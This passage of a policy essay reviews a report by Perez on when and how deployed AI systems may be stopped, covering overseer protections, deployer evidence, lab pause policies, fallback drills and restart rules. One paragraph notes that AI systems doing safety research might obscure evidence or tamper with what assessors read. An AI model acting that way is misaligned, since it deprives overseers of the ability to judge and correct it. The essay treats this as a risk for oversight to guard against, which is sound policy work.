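Front-line staff may notice trouble long before a reviewer does. A benefits office could copy the rule that California adopted for refineries after the Chevron fire. Any caseworker could recommend suspending the system, and a manager who knows what the suspension would do would make the decision.

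The AI Act already requires deployers to give overseers authority, but Articles 14 and 26 do not protect an overseer whose employer punishes her for stopping a system needlessly. The nearest protections mostly cover people who report problems. EU law protects those who report breaches of the Act, and California and Connecticut prohibit retaliation against safety staff at leading AI developers who report a catastrophic risk. A clerk who halts a run after the twentieth complaint has not necessarily reported a breach, so these laws may not protect her.

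Her protection would have to cover false alarms. Even the clerk whose stops raised the system's value by half was mistaken in about 89% of them. If the law protected only correct stops, she could be punished for most of hers. A better model is *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), in which the US Supreme Court recognised a worker's right to refuse a task that he reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. The law could similarly protect anyone who stops a system because a named trigger has occurred or because she reasonably believes it is doing harm.

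The main drawback of this protection is more needless stops. An overseer with no useful evidence would do more damage if she felt freer to act on her hunches, so the protection works best alongside named triggers. It also would not guarantee that people act, as the pilots who continue unstable approaches show. An employer could record each time a trigger occurred and whether anyone stopped the system, which would at least show whether staff were ignoring the rule.

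For physical equipment, Perez would go further and require a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge. His example is an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat when the only person in the house is a child with no account. The rule is a good one for ovens because they are safe once they are off.

### Evidence the company does not control

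A trigger is of little use if the company can withhold the evidence. Airlines also depend on manufacturers, but as Perez points out, they have their own engineers and flight data, and independent investigators examine accidents. A company that uses an AI model usually cannot inspect it, and regulators are only beginning to learn how.

Perez proposes three changes to the AI Act to make better use of what deployers see:

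- Deployers would get access to the provider's records of how it tested the system.
- They would report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time, whereas now they must tell the provider first.
- Credible evidence from a deployer would oblige the authority to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

These changes are modest and would cost little, since the provider must already compile the test records. The last would probably help most, because an authority that receives a complaint from a member of the public currently only has to take it into account. Perez would also give outside evaluators a legal right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings. That would cost more, and each additional person with access to a model adds a security risk. He leaves open how to oversee the evaluators.

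Outside access matters for the leading laboratories' promises to pause, because each laboratory decides for itself whether it has reached the point at which it promised to act. OpenAI's policy is to halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" capability level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused the internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued. Outsiders could not easily tell whether these measures were enough.

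Anthropic's policy describes three situations its competitors might be in, and Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment "as needed" in two of them. Google DeepMind commits to withholding a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. Perez found that neither policy, nor OpenAI's, provides for halting a model already in use. Anthropic also concedes in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and may be able to obscure the evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence for that stage. Perez rightly doubts that this is enough, because a high standard does not help much if the system under assessment has tampered with what the assessors read.

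In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, with the same access as employees and the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. It would be a real improvement on laboratories judging themselves, but the evaluators would work under contract, and no law would require a laboratory to stop because of what they found.

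Outside evaluation demands more expertise than any of the other remedies. It helps a great deal when the company knows something that outsiders could understand if they saw it. If nobody can judge the outputs, evaluators can't either, though they can still examine incident records, test results and what the system had access to.

### Practising the stop

People are more likely to stop a system if they know they can manage without it. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep up a minimum service during an interruption, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. He found no existing rule that requires them to be able to do this without AI.

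The benefits office could test its fallback by switching the system off one night a month and processing the batch by hand. Managers would learn whether the stop button works, and caseworkers would stay in practice. The office would lose about a thirtieth of the system's benefit and would have to keep enough trained staff, which could easily cost more than that loss.

In return, the office could stop on much weaker evidence. When each stop did 20 units of harm and a harmful run did 50, the clerk's hit rate had to be about 69 times her false-alarm rate. If a good fallback reduced the harm of a stop to 2 units, a ratio of about six would be enough. The clerk would be no better at judging outputs, but a sign that was too unreliable before might now be worth using.

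A rehearsal should include every company that would have to help stop the system. Perez recommends a plan that binds all of them before the system goes into use. His example is Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Security companies and internet organisations worked together to contain it, but they were volunteers, and one participant later said that nobody could force the others to do anything because they would quit.

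One reason to keep stops short is that even a well-rehearsed fallback may perform worse than the system it replaces, as the specialists did in the cancer software example.

### When the system may start again

None of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey specifies who may approve restarting a stopped system, or on what evidence. Without such a rule, a company can restart a faulty system the next morning, or a government can keep a sound one switched off indefinitely.

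Perez proposes that an emergency stop order should include reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, and specify what must happen before the system can restart and who will certify that it has happened. American environmental law provides a partial precedent, because the federal regulator can issue an emergency order lasting up to 60 days when going to court first is impracticable. The AI Kill Switch Act would let companies challenge an order but sets no time limit and no conditions for restarting. If the June directive had followed Perez's proposal, Anthropic would have known from the first day what it had to fix, and the government would have had to defend its evidence to extend the stop.

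If an order expires unless renewed, an overstretched regulator may let it lapse while the system is still harmful. Where the harm could be catastrophic, it would be safer to keep the system off until the company shows that it has met the conditions, with a quick way for the company to appeal.

The conditions for restarting the system also need care. The benefits office might allow a restart if the system made fewer than ten mistakes on 500 fresh test cases. A faulty system that gets 3% of cases wrong would pass that test about 7% of the time. If the provider could keep trying, that system would have about a 20% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The office should therefore require the provider to explain what it changed before each new attempt. It should also allow a quick restart after a false alarm, for instance when complaints rose because the government had cut benefits.

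### When to refuse deployment

A duty to stop cannot prevent harm that is complete before anyone could notice it. For AI systems that could cause such harm, the law would have to apply before deployment, much as Bainbridge advised against building plants whose failures would be too fast and too serious to control. European law on industrial accidents already has a similar rule, which requires governments to prohibit sites from operating if their safety measures are seriously deficient.

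A regulator could ask a provider how long it would take for a sign of harm to appear, for someone or something to respond, and for the stop to take effect. If these steps together take longer than the harm takes to become irreversible, the stop will come too late. An AI agent that can send a company's money abroad in 20 seconds would fail this test if a member of staff checked its payments every hour.

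A bank's AI payment system would pass if the bank held each large payment for a day, because a sign of harm could then appear before the money moved. Perez recommends delays like this for actions that are hard to reverse, such as transferring money, deleting files or sending certain messages, though only where the possible harm justifies the wait. A delay is often less disruptive than a ban. It would not help with a recruitment tool that turns away good candidates, because no sign of the harm would appear by the next day. The employer would have to look for evidence of it, perhaps by interviewing a random sample of the people the tool rejected. If a provider could not describe any sign that would appear in time, the regulator would have good reason to refuse approval.

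To apply this test, people need to know how a system could cause harm and how quickly, which they may know even if they cannot judge its outputs. For an entirely new use, though, it may be that nobody knows, and a strict regulator would then refuse some systems that would have done a lot of good. The cancer software might fail the test, since a bad treatment plan can kill a patient before anyone realises it was bad. But a specialist's bad plan can do the same, and more of the specialists' patients die. A fair rule would therefore allow a system if a well-run trial has shown that people do better with it than without it, even if nobody can catch its errors in time.
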